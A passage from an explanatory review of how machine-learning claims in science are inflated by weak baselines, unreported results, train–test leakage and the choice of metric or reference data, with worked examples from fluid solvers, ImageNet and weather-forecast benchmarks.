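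When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure about a paper, they passed it, which would make their count of unfair comparisons too low. But McGreivy graded every paper and Hakim assessed the numerical methods equation by equation, so there is no figure for how often two independent graders would agree. McGreivy and Hakim also emailed each paper's authors and received 15 replies, covering 23 papers. Seven agreed, six disagreed and two added information. They changed six of the 76 grades as a result.

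Of the 14 papers with strong baselines, only three stated a speed-up as their main result, and the largest was four to five times, whereas papers with weak baselines claimed speed-ups of up to a million times.

A paper that uses a weak baseline hasn't shown that its learned solver is faster, though the solver may still be. McGreivy's doctoral thesis, *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), estimates that about 17 of the 76 papers would still report a speed-up against strong baselines. That may be too low, since 14 papers already had a strong baseline and three of the ten re-run methods were still faster. If the same share of all 60 weak comparisons held up, the total would be about 30. Neither figure is reliable, and finding out which solvers are faster would require re-running the remaining comparisons.

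### Missing negative results

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers leave unfavourable results out of their papers. They collected all 400 papers that cited one influential learned flow solver and kept the 232 whose abstracts described results as good or bad. Of these abstracts, 220 (94.8 percent) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones.

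They consider this share unusually high compared with other fields. But abstracts are short and meant to promote the paper, and a team whose first design fails will normally improve it before publishing. We therefore can't tell from this figure whether researchers hid their failures or fixed them.

Their other test compares the 76 papers that claimed a faster method with a sample of 60 papers that used PINNs to solve fluid equations. All 60 used a numerical solver to produce the data for checking accuracy, so their authors must have seen how long the solver took. Training a PINN usually takes hours or days, while a numerical solver needs minutes at most.

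McGreivy and Hakim call this a natural experiment because the papers address similar equations and differ mainly in whether the authors had favorable speed results. If that didn't affect what authors reported, both groups should mention speed about equally often.

| | Papers claiming a faster method | PINN papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 76 | 60 |
| Compare speed in the abstract | 61 (80%) | 5 (8%) |
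| Compare speed anywhere | 76 (100%) | 7 (12%) |

The gap exaggerates the bias because the two groups were chosen differently. Papers had to compare speed to enter the first group, which guarantees the 100 percent in the bottom row, but PINN papers did not have to. Of the seven PINN papers that did compare speed, five (71 percent) mentioned it in the abstract, close to the first group's 80 percent.

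The stronger evidence for reporting bias is that 53 of the 60 PINN papers never mentioned how their speed compared with a solver's. It is unclear how unusual that is, because McGreivy and Hakim excluded papers on fast methods that also left speed out and didn't say how many there were. There were probably few, since speed is the main reason to build a surrogate, so some reporting bias seems likely.

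Authors may also leave out that PINNs are slow because they think it is already well known, or because they care about something else, such as avoiding a grid. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that their evidence of reporting bias is not proof.

Some of their evidence doesn't depend on a comparison group. Six papers gave running times for only some of their equations, and three compared their method with a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the main text.

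In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy describes how, as a doctoral student, he tried a PINN on a simple equation from plasma physics. It gave a wrong answer at first, and he needed extensive tuning to get one that looked right. On slightly harder equations, no amount of tuning worked. He presented these failures only on a poster at an obscure conference, and a friend who had also failed with PINNs mentioned it only when asked. McGreivy writes that it took four years for anyone to publish a paper on how PINNs fail.

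### Replies from researchers who build learned solvers

Some developers of learned solvers agreed with the review. Stephan Hoyer, who worked on WeatherBench 2, leads a Google Research team that had independently reached similar conclusions. McGreivy reports that Hoyer called the review "a nice summary of why I moved on from [AI] for PDEs" to weather and climate. Lorena Barba, a professor at George Washington University who had already criticised hype in the field, saw the review as solid evidence for her concerns.

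Johannes Brandstetter, a professor in Linz and co-founder of a company that sells AI-driven simulations, argued that learned solvers might do better on complex industrial problems. The review can't settle this, because most of its papers deal with simpler cases. The objection is plausible, since conventional solvers are at their best on simple shapes, but it hasn't been tested. Brandstetter also has a personal stake, because a learned solver by Brandstetter and colleagues was one of the ten that McGreivy and Hakim re-ran. It went from "much faster" than its baseline to about 1,000 times slower.

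In the commentary *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, Brandstetter (2024) accepts that fair comparison is difficult and calls for stronger benchmark problems. The two sides therefore agree on much of the remedy, though they disagree about the prospects.

By 2026, other reviews were citing the audit. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) uses its findings as a prime example of exaggerated claims and attributes part of the problem to authors from outside fluid mechanics, who may not know which numerical method is fastest. Huang and colleagues grade claims by the quality of their evidence. In all three of their case studies, claims such as speed-up and generalization got the lowest grades, while claims of accuracy on data like the training data held up in at least some cases. Both reviews quote the audit's count, which ended in April 2023, so it is unclear whether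 papers on fluids have improved since.

### A repeat count for structural design

Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, carried out a similar count for topology optimization, which decides where to put a given amount of material in a part to make it, for example, as stiff as possible. They drew a random sample from 709 papers that had passed an automatic screening, and read 57 that were openly available. Of these, 28 mainly claimed a gain in speed or cost.

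Two runs of a language model graded each paper, and a model settled their disagreements. Eight of the 28 papers (29 percent) failed because they compared designs that were not equally good. With so few papers, the 95 percent confidence interval is 13 to 49 percent. When Yang and Wang reviewed the grades, they counted 11 failures. If the cases the models marked as doubtful also counted as failures, the share would be 79 percent.

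The graders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa for their agreement on whether the designs were equally good was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models from a different company agreed with the graders no better.

Comparisons in this field may be no fairer than those in fluid simulation, despite the 29 percent figure. McGreivy and Hakim could fail a paper because they knew of a faster method or had run one, whereas Yang and Wang's graders needed evidence in the paper itself. The graders found no proven case of an inefficient conventional method, but 15 of the 28 papers gave too little information to decide.

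Re-running the code revealed problems that were not apparent from the papers' text. Seven of the 28 papers linked to public code, and Yang and Wang got six to run. Of those six methods, two kept their advantage over conventional methods, one lost most of it, one did worse, and two could not be compared. The method that lost most of its advantage was a network that predicts how well a material conducts heat. The timings in its paper implied that it was at least 2,280 times faster than a conventional solver, but it was only 3.6 times faster than a direct solution of the same equations. The graders had not failed this paper for using an inefficient baseline.

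Reviewers of a new paper rarely have time for such tests. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tried handing the work to a language model, Claude Opus 5. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which proposed a new deep-learning method. For each task, the model wrote a program that had 30 minutes to train a baseline, without a graphics processor or any previously trained network. They scored the result as follows:

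baseline strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

The trivial score is the score of a rule such as always predicting the average. If that rule scores 50 percent, the published method 90 and the new baseline 88, the baseline's strength is (88 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 95 percent. The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5 percent, and the baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 of them.

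This check is promising, but 12 of 36 is not a rate of unfair comparisons, because the original papers may have included good baselines and a method can have value beyond its accuracy. The baselines also had advantages, as their instructions often stated the published score and the language model may have seen the papers or data during its training. They were not always simple either, and 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used PyTorch, a neural-network library. On six tasks the baseline recovered less than half of the published gain, so the check can also support a paper's claim.

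### Research on fewer datasets

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied how machine-learning papers choose their test problems, which counting baselines doesn't assess. It covered 133 research tasks from 2015 to 2020, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to the datasets they used.

Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers on a task use all its datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. With their correction for small samples, a task whose five datasets were used 58, 20, 10, 7 and 5 times has a coefficient of about 0.60, which was the median for a task in 2020. Allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was smaller in language processing.

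Twelve institutions also introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses that Koch and colleagues could trace. In at least half of the computer-vision tasks, 72 percent or more of the datasets researchers used were made for other tasks. Researchers now also use ImageNet, for example, to test programs that generate images.

Concentration on a few datasets makes methods easier to compare, because they can only share a leaderboard if they are tested on the same data. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy and that large datasets are expensive to make. The risks are that a field adapts to the quirks of a few datasets and that the makers of those datasets decide what counts as progress. The study measures how often papers use each dataset, so it can't show whether this has happened. Its catalogue was also compiled partly by volunteers and automatic keyword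 searches, although the trend held up in several checks.

### Registered reports and challenge problems

McGreivy and Hakim recommend that papers compare a learned solver with both numerical solvers and other learned solvers, and explain why the numerical method is a strong choice. They think a paper should be rejected for an unfair comparison, but not for failing to beat a baseline.

They also propose that machine-learning journals and conferences accept registered reports. Reviewers would judge a plan before the authors run any experiments, and an accepted plan would guarantee publication whatever the result. This would remove the incentive to hide a slow running time or to change the baseline after seeing the scores. Registered reports would help with weak baselines only if a reviewer knows the numerical methods well enough to spot one in the plan.

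They also propose that funding agencies pay domain scientists to set challenge problems, modelled on CASP, a contest held every two years to predict the shapes of proteins. A good challenge problem would be unsolved or extremely tedious to solve by standard methods, its answers would be checkable, and scientists would agree that solving it matters. If no conventional method can solve the problem, nobody can choose a weak one to compare with. Most of PDEBench would not qualify, because conventional solvers produced its answers, some in less than a second.

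Challenge problems would not reduce concentration, and a successful one would attract even more research to a single dataset. Koch and colleagues therefore want money for people at less wealthy institutions to build their own datasets. They doubt that rewarding dataset creation would be enough, because in most of the tasks they studied, researchers were already creating more new datasets than they borrowed but using the new ones less.

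## Leakage between training and test data

Leakage gives a model information that it would not have in real use, so it can make a comparison unfair even when every baseline is strong. An expert can often spot a weak baseline by reading the paper, but leakage tends to be visible only in the code or data files. In studies that measured it, leakage changed ImageNet accuracy by about a percentage point or less and weather forecast errors by up to 5 percent. Effects of this size can change the ranking of methods that score close together, but they do not explain the large gains of the past decade.

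### Four ways for information to leak

Duplicates are the simplest case. Suppose a model classifies 80 percent of new photographs correctly, and 50 of the 1,000 test photographs are also in its training data. If it has memorised those 50, it gets all of them right along with 760 of the other 950, and scores 81 percent. The general formula is:

inflation = share of test items that leaked × (accuracy on leaked items − accuracy on the rest)

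Here that is 5 percent of 20 points, or one point.

Data can also leak between neighbouring moments in time. A random split of hourly temperature readings may put the 2 p.m. reading in the test data and the 1 p.m. and 3 p.m. readings in the training data. A program that averages those two readings will score well without being able to forecast.

Leakage also occurs when a model's inputs include information that would not be available at the time of prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included patients' blood-pressure drugs. Doctors prescribe those drugs after the diagnosis, so the model would not have had this information about a new patient.

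Tuning on the test data leaks information through the researcher's choices. If a researcher trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score, that choice depends on the test images, even though none of the versions was trained on them.

### Leakage in 17 fields

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. They found 22 such reviews from 17 fields, and all 22 reported leakage. Together the reviews identified 294 affected papers.

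The 294 papers are not a sample, so they don't show how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the number as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

They sort the errors into eight types. Besides the kinds described above, these include having no test data, using the test data to choose the input variables, and putting different samples from one patient in both the training and test sets. They also count a test set that is narrower than the claim, such as X-rays from one hospital used to support a claim about all hospitals. No information from the test set reaches the model in that case, so distribution shift seems a better name for it.

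To see how much leakage matters, Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research that predicts civil wars from facts such as a country's income and form of government. Of 124 papers, 12 met their criteria, which included sharing complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only ones that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

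In one of the four studies, the researchers filled gaps in the training and test data together, so the filled-in values carried information across the split. Two others incorrectly reused a dataset whose gaps had been filled. The fourth used inputs that were proxies for the outcome.

The usual score in this field is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen war case above a randomly chosen peaceful one, and random guessing scores 0.5. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had also raised the simple models' scores, but the complex models were better at using the false clues. Leakage can therefore change a ranking even when every method trains on the same flawed data.

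Kapoor and Narayanan recommend shared benchmarks with secret test data where possible, because an impartial organiser then makes the split. A shared dataset is not enough by itself, since seven of the 22 reviews found problems in work on standard datasets, often because those datasets had no fixed split or metric.

### Separating the years in weather data

WeatherBench holds out whole years for testing because a random split would put similar weather in both the training and test data. With hourly data, if a random tenth of the hours went into the test data, 99 percent of them would have the hour before or after in the training data.

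Holding out whole years for testing leaves a risk of leakage only at the boundary between the training and test periods. The first version of WeatherBench also avoids overlap there. Its last training map is from 11 p.m. on 31 December 2016, and the first three-day forecast scored is for 4 January 2017.

Even when whole years are held out for testing, a model can train on data from after a test year. Ryan Keisler tested his 2022 model on 2012, 2016 and 2020 and trained it on most of the years in between. When it forecast the weather of 2012, it had already learned from 2013, which would have been impossible at the time. The advantage is probably small, because one year's weather is little help in predicting a particular day in another. WeatherBench 2 removes it by testing on 2020, which comes after all of Keisler's training years.

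*GraphCast* (2022) used a stricter rule. It trained on data from 1979 to 2015 and used data from 2016 and 2017 to choose the design. Neither the researchers nor the training software had access to the data for 2018 to 2021 until the design was final. It then retrained that design on longer periods that always ended before the test year.

The version of GraphCast in WeatherBench 2 was trained on data up to 2019, and Pangu-Weather on data up to 2017. GraphCast's developers found that more recent training data lowers the error, so a difference between the two models' errors in 2020 may partly reflect GraphCast's two extra years of data. This makes the comparison less equal, but it isn't leakage, because both models' training data ended before the test year.

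### Nine hours of future observations

Separating the years can't remove future information from the map that a forecast starts from. ERA5, as mentioned earlier, uses observations from 12-hour windows, while the operational analysis uses only three hours on either side, because a real forecast can't wait longer. The look-ahead, meaning how far beyond the start time the observations extend, therefore depends on the hour:

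| Start time (UTC) | ERA5 window | ERA5 look-ahead | Operational look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 21 to 09 | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| 06 | 21 to 09 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 09 to 21 | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| 18 | 09 to 21 | 3 hours | 3 hours |

A six-hour forecast that starts from ERA5 at 00 UTC has an advantage because its starting map reflects observations made up to three hours after the time it is supposed to predict.

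GraphCast's developers started their forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC, when ERA5 and the operational analysis include observations from equally far into the future. Rasp and colleagues report that GraphCast's RMSE was up to 5 percent lower for forecasts started at 00 and 12 UTC. *GenCast* (2023) describes the same consistent advantage for a probabilistic model. If a machine-learning model starts from ERA5 at 00 UTC and beats an operational physical forecast by less than 5 percent, the future observations in ERA5 could account for the entire lead.

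The windows also affect WeatherBench 2's scores, making the machine-learning models' errors relative to the IFS zigzag every six hours. From 00 to 06 UTC, both maps come from the same ERA5 window, so a model only has to imitate the physical model that connects them. From 06 to 12 UTC, it also has to predict the corrections from new observations, which is harder. The GraphCast study doesn't show this pattern because it scored forecasts only every 12 hours.

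WeatherBench 2 nevertheless starts its forecasts at 00 and 12 UTC. Two of its main baselines, the IFS ensemble and the physical forecasts that start from ERA5, were available only for those times. Most earlier tests of machine-learning models had used the same times, so Rasp and colleagues could include those results directly. Starting at 06 and 18 UTC would also have created new inequalities, because the operational analyses for those hours go through fewer rounds of correction and the HRES forecasts run for only 3.75 days instead of ten.

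Starting machine-learning models from ERA5 is reasonable as long as readers compare them with the right baseline. Physical forecasts that start from ERA5 have the same look-ahead, so a machine-learning model's lead over them can't come from future observations. WeatherBench 2 also lists versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast that start from operational data, and their scores are very similar to those of the ERA5 versions.

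### A fixed training period for every model

WeatherBench 2 lets each team choose its own training years. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of climate simulators that limits every team to the same period. Eight machine-learning models from six groups had to simulate the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, given the observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice. The models could train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, and any validation data had to come from the same years, which leaves 2015 to 2024 as a test period. One group trained on 1979 to 2008 and used the remaining six years for validation.

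AIMIP also bars models from using the concentration of carbon dioxide as an input. The concentration has risen steadily, so a model can infer the date from it. The model could then learn that a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, occurs at a particular concentration, instead of learning how the atmosphere responds to a warm ocean. This would improve its simulation of the training years but not of later ones.

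These rules protect only results from the test period. Some of AIMIP's measures cover the full simulation, and 36 of its 46 full years are training data, so a good score on those measures may partly reflect memorization. Some of the models also had earlier versions trained on different years. If their developers had seen results for 2015 to 2024 while choosing the design, retraining on the permitted years would not remove that influence.

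### When simulated test data are merely easy

PDEBench uses the same solver to generate the training and test simulations for an equation. Takamoto and colleagues made the 90/10 split by simulation, so successive time steps of a simulation are not divided between the training and test sets. Randomly splitting individual time steps would clearly have caused leakage.

Whole simulations can still be very similar, like collapsing water columns that differ only slightly in radius. Kapoor and Narayanan treat dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence.

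For an engineer who needs predictions for thousands more columns with radii in the same range, the test score is a fair estimate of the error to expect, because the test is as easy as the engineer's task. If someone cites the same score as evidence that the network can predict water flow in general, the similarity between the training and test columns counts as leakage.

PDEBench also stores each setting of an equation in a separate file, so test simulations in a file have the same viscosity or flow speed as the training simulations. The standard test therefore doesn't measure how accurate a network is on a new value, or at times later than those in its training data. When Takamoto and colleagues trained the FNO on only the first half of the time steps for the advection and Burgers' equations, its error rose steadily over the remaining steps.

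The lack of a separate validation set is a more serious problem, because choosing settings on the test data is leakage whatever the results are used to claim. Takamoto and colleagues apparently looked at test errors when they chose how to train the U-Net. This probably had little effect on the score, because they compared only three options and the winner was more stable on every problem. The risk is much greater for a researcher who tries hundreds of settings on the ten test simulations of three-dimensional gas.

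McGreivy and Hakim's review of learned solvers did not count papers that tuned on test data, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

With simulated data, researchers can fix leakage by generating new test simulations after they finish the model. At PDEBench's reported solver speed, 100 new simulations of a viscous gas on the 512 × 512 grid would take about 16 hours.

### Duplicate photographs in ImageNet

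ImageNet's training and validation images were collected separately, but some photographs ended up in both sets. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compared images pixel by pixel and found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) used a neural network that measures image similarity and found 789 identical images, or 1.58 percent of the validation set, and another 1.78 percent that were nearly identical, such as the same person in a different pose.

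Surprisingly, these duplicates lower ImageNet scores. In 98.6 percent of the identical cases, the validation image and its training copy have different labels, probably because the same photograph turned up in searches for two classes. A model that has learned the training label then gets the validation image wrong. Ramos and colleagues measured the accuracy of two networks on the affected images:

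| Validation images | Number | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| Copy or near-copy in training data, same label | 812 | 96.1% | 95.4% |
| Copy or near-copy in training data, different label | 868 | 31.0% | 32.3% |

By the inflation formula, the copies with the same label raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about a quarter of a point, while those with a different label lowered it by almost 0.9 points. Leaving out all the copies raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.63 points and ResNet-152's by 0.69, so the gap between them barely changes.

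Memorisation may explain only part of the loss in accuracy. *Flaws of ImageNet* also reports that removing exact duplicates raised accuracy by 1 point for EfficientNetV2, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, and by 0.7 points for OpenCLIP, which had learned from captioned web images. OpenCLIP had never seen the conflicting labels, so most of the loss probably comes from photographs that fit two classes.

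### Test images in web data

Many recent models learn from hundreds of millions of images from the web, which is also the source of ImageNet's photographs, so their developers can include test images without knowing it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports an early search of the model's training data for copies of images from the test sets used in the paper. The median overlap was 2.2 percent, and removing the copies rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest overlap was 21.5 percent, in a test of guessing the country where a photograph was taken, but it raised the score by only 0.2 points.

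*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises this check for assuming that the overlapping images are like the rest of the test set. CLIP's developers had acknowledged this difficulty. On one video test, accuracy was 20 percent lower on the overlapping items, which memorisation can't explain. The 2024 study instead removed test images that overlapped with YFCC100M, a Flickr collection that was part of CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2, whose photographs also come from Flickr.

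The most detailed figures for ImageNet come from Ramos and colleagues, who searched LAION, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, and found copies or near-copies of 4.64 percent of ImageNet's test images. They then tested a version of OpenCLIP trained on LAION. It correctly classified 67.7 percent of the 2,281 validation images that they had found in LAION and 53.5 percent of the others, so leakage may have raised its overall accuracy by about 0.64 percentage points.

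This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Photographs that appear in several places on the web may show their subject more clearly, in which case OpenCLIP would have done better on them anyway. But the search was deliberately conservative and would have missed many copies. In a trial with images that the researchers had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered, it found only 16 percent of the matching pairs.

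An advantage of this size matters when comparing a model trained on web data with one trained only on ImageNet. The best web-trained model mentioned earlier scored 89.3 percent, against 86.0 for the best ImageNet-only network. If its training data overlapped with ImageNet as much as LAION does, leakage would explain about a fifth of the lead. Leakage might explain all of a half-point lead.

The same problem is larger for language models, because test questions and answers are often available online. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that this widely used coding test had lost its value, partly because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data.

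Developers who know their training data can check it for overlap with test data with little effort. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) gives an example from a different task, matching photographs to long descriptions. The developers ran a copy-detection program, which flagged 1,195 possible pairs, and inspected the pairs by hand. They confirmed 15 overlaps among 25,417 test images, listed them, and rescored three models without those images. No model's average score changed by more than 0.02 points.

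## Scoring the same predictions with other metrics and other reference data

Even when the data are clean and the baselines strong, the ranking of methods can depend on the metric and on the reference data used as the truth. Researchers can check both with little extra work by re-scoring existing predictions. In weather forecasting, such checks have reversed the order of leading methods.

### Squared error and blurred forecasts

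Suppose a region has ten cells and a storm will hit either cell 3 or cell 5, with equal probability. A cell counts as 1 if the storm hits it and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average squared error over the ten cells.

| Forecast | Error if cell 3 is hit | Error if cell 5 is hit | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm in cell 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Half a storm in each of cells 3 and 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
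| No storm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first forecast describes weather that can happen, but if the storm hits cell 5, the forecast is wrong both there and in the cell where it put the storm. Forecasting half a storm in each of the two cells halves the expected error, although such weather never occurs. Forecasting no storm has the same expected error as the first forecast.

The general rule for any quantity is:

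expected squared error = variance of the outcome + (forecast − average outcome)²

The best forecast by RMSE is the average of all possible outcomes. A forecast of one realistic outcome drawn at random from them has twice the expected squared error, so its RMSE is about 41 percent higher.

Developers train most single-forecast weather networks to minimise squared error, which teaches the networks to blur their forecasts. Rasp and colleagues measured this blur in WeatherBench 2 by splitting each forecast map into waves of different lengths. For most quantities, the networks' maps lost short waves over the first three days and then stayed about equally sharp. This fits the networks' training, which covered forecasts of one to three days. For Hurricane Laura in 2020, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast predicted a reasonable track but made the storm too weak.

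GraphCast's winds also became too slow as the forecasts grew longer. It predicts the west–east and south–north parts of the wind separately. If a west wind and an east wind of 10 metres per second are equally likely, their average is calm air. Pangu-Weather's winds do not have this bias.

### Rainfall by category

Blur does most damage to rainfall forecasts, because rain is patchy and a few heavy showers account for much of the squared error. Weather services therefore use a score called SEEPS, short for stable equitable error in probability space. It sorts each day's rain at each place into three categories. Dry means less than 0.25 mm, and the boundary between light and heavy rain makes light days twice as common as heavy ones at that place. Each wrong category carries a penalty that depends on how often the place is dry. For a place that is dry half the time, the formula in WeatherBench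 2 gives these penalties:

| | Dry day | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Forecast light | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Forecast heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

At such a place half the days are dry, a third have light rain and a sixth have heavy rain. Always forecasting light rain gives an average penalty of ½ × 1 + ⅙ × 3 = 1, and always forecasting dry or always forecasting heavy rain also gives 1. A model that forecasts drizzle everywhere every day therefore scores no better than any other constant forecast.

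In WeatherBench 2, the physical HRES forecast scored best for rainfall on SEEPS, and blurrier forecasts, such as the IFS ensemble average, scored worse. The order was reversed on RMSE. Both results use ERA5's rainfall, which is one of its weaker variables, and Rasp and colleagues regard the rainfall scores as a placeholder until better data are available. The reversal still shows that a claim to have the best rainfall forecast is incomplete unless the metric is specified.

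### Turning single forecasts into probabilities

The CRPS, WeatherBench 2's metric for ensembles, rewards a forecaster who gives probabilities instead of choosing between a sharp guess and a blurred one. Suppose half the members of an ensemble put the storm in cell 3 and half put it in cell 5. In each of these two cells, the members' average distance from the outcome is ½. Subtracting half the average distance between two members, which is ¼, leaves ¼. Averaged over all ten cells, the ensemble's CRPS is 0.05. The sharp forecast and the blurred forecast of two half-storms give no probabilities, so their CRPS is the absolute error, which averages 0.1 for each, worse than the ensemble's 0.05.

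The same score has a second form, which matters for extremes:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or less, and H(x) is 1 if the value was x or less and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the squared difference between F(x) and H(x) is the Brier score, the standard score for a yes-or-no forecast. The CRPS integrates this score over all thresholds.

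HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather each produce a single forecast, so the CRPS alone can't make the comparison between them fair. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) proposes first converting every model's forecasts into probabilities by the same procedure. For each place and forecast length, the procedure uses a year of forecasts and their outcomes to find the probabilities with the lowest average CRPS. The only constraint is that a higher forecast must never lead to lower predicted values. That lowest average is the model's potential CRPS, or PC.

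In a four-day example, a model forecasts 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees and the outcomes are 11, 15, 13 and 18. The second day had a lower forecast than the third but a higher outcome, so the procedure gives both days the same prediction, a half chance each of 13 and 15 degrees. The first and last days get their exact outcomes. The CRPS is 0 on those two days and 0.5 on the others, so the PC is 0.25 degrees. Lowering every forecast by three degrees would not change the PC, because only the order of the forecasts matters. Four days are far too few for a meaningful fit, and Gneiting and colleagues used about 730 forecasts per place.

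They first tested the PC on simulated data, with four forecasts that contained the same information but aimed at different targets, such as the average outcome or a value exceeded only one time in ten. RMSE, absolute error and a score for high values each ranked a different forecast first. RMSE ranged from 7.58 to 12.46 across the four forecasts, while the PC was 3.52 for all of them.

Gneiting and colleagues used WeatherBench 2 to compare HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from the same operational analysis, which also served as the reference. GraphCast had the lowest PC for surface pressure, temperature and wind speed at every forecast length from one to ten days. Its lead in RMSE is therefore not due only to blurring. Pangu-Weather generally scored better than HRES on pressure and wind but worse on temperature.

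The PC measures how good a forecast could be after correction, a benefit that people who use the raw forecast don't get. The procedure also fits its probabilities to the same year on which it scores them, which somewhat improves every model's score. Even so, the PC of HRES was close to the actual CRPS of the European centre's ensemble, though slightly too low at one day and too high at seven to ten days. The PC is computed separately for each place and quantity, so it can't detect forecasts that are inconsistent across places or quantities.

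### Scoring forecasts of extremes

Blur should degrade forecasts of extreme weather most, but published comparisons of learned and physical models on extremes have reached different conclusions. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts two of them. Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that learned models predict record heat, cold and wind less well than physical ones, while Olivetti and Messori (2024) found learned models marginally better on the most extreme 5 percent of heat and wind events.

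Part of the disagreement comes from scoring only the days on which a record occurred. Someone who forecasts a record every day gets a perfect result on those days, and their false alarms on other days don't count. Scoring this way favours any method that forecasts extremes more often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by scoring every day but counting only what happens beyond a threshold. The paper converts the forecasts to probabilities as for the PC, raises every forecast value and outcome below the threshold to the threshold, then computes the CRPS. With a threshold of 35 degrees, a forecast of 33 and an outcome of 34 both become 35, and the score is 0. If a forecast gives equal chances to 33 and 37 and the outcome is 34, the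 score is 0.5, which penalizes the partial false alarm. If the outcome is 37, the same forecast again scores 0.5, but a forecast of 33 with certainty scores 2.

Biegert and colleagues applied this weighted potential CRPS to WeatherBench 2 with thresholds up to the highest value in 41 years of ERA5. The ranking of the models hardly changed as the threshold rose. For monthly records, GraphCast scored better than HRES for every quantity and forecast length. In a location-by-location comparison of values above the 99th percentile, FuXi was best in 28 percent of cases, GraphCast in 26 percent and HRES in 19 percent.

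Those figures use ERA5 both as the reference and as the networks' starting point, which puts HRES at a disadvantage. Biegert and colleagues also describe a companion study of record heat, cold and wind in 2022, in which HRES and three networks started from the same analysis and were scored against it. On the days when records occurred, HRES looked best. By the weighted potential CRPS, it was best at short forecast lengths and had no consistent lead after that. The networks forecast records less often than HRES, so most of their errors were misses, while most of HRES's were false alarms. The networks' forecasts still contained useful information about extremes, but a user would have to correct their muted values to see it.

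### Record heat and the choice of reference

Wessel and colleagues responded to Zhang and colleagues' finding by comparing ensembles, because a single HRES run and a network trained on squared error are meant to predict different things. In record heat, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the physical ensemble's average more than 80 percent of the time, which makes it look good on those days without being a better forecast.

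In the test on land temperatures, a record is a value above the highest in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. When scored against the operational analysis, the two learned ensembles did clearly better than the physical one. Three days ahead, the Brier score for records was lower than the raw IFS ensemble's by 24 percent for WeatherNext 2, 21 percent for GenCast, and 14 percent for the IFS ensemble after statistical correction. Depending on the forecast length, 39 to 45 percent of the records lay above every member of the raw IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2.

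Most of this lead disappeared when Wessel and colleagues scored the same forecasts against ERA5. The learned ensembles were still ahead on records at 12 UTC, which is daytime over most land, but the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score at 00 UTC. The two references share only 317,268 record cases for 2022, out of 622,799 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis. Both counts use thresholds from ERA5, so the operational analysis exceeds them more easily wherever it is systematically warmer than ERA5.

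*Beyond the record* (2026) has a similar result for single forecasts two days ahead in 2020. Precision is the share of forecast records that occurred, recall is the share of actual records that the model forecast, and F1 combines the two into a score between 0 and 1.

| Record heat | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES, against ERA5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Pangu-Weather, against ERA5 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
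| HRES, against the operational analysis | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Pangu-Weather, against the operational analysis | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

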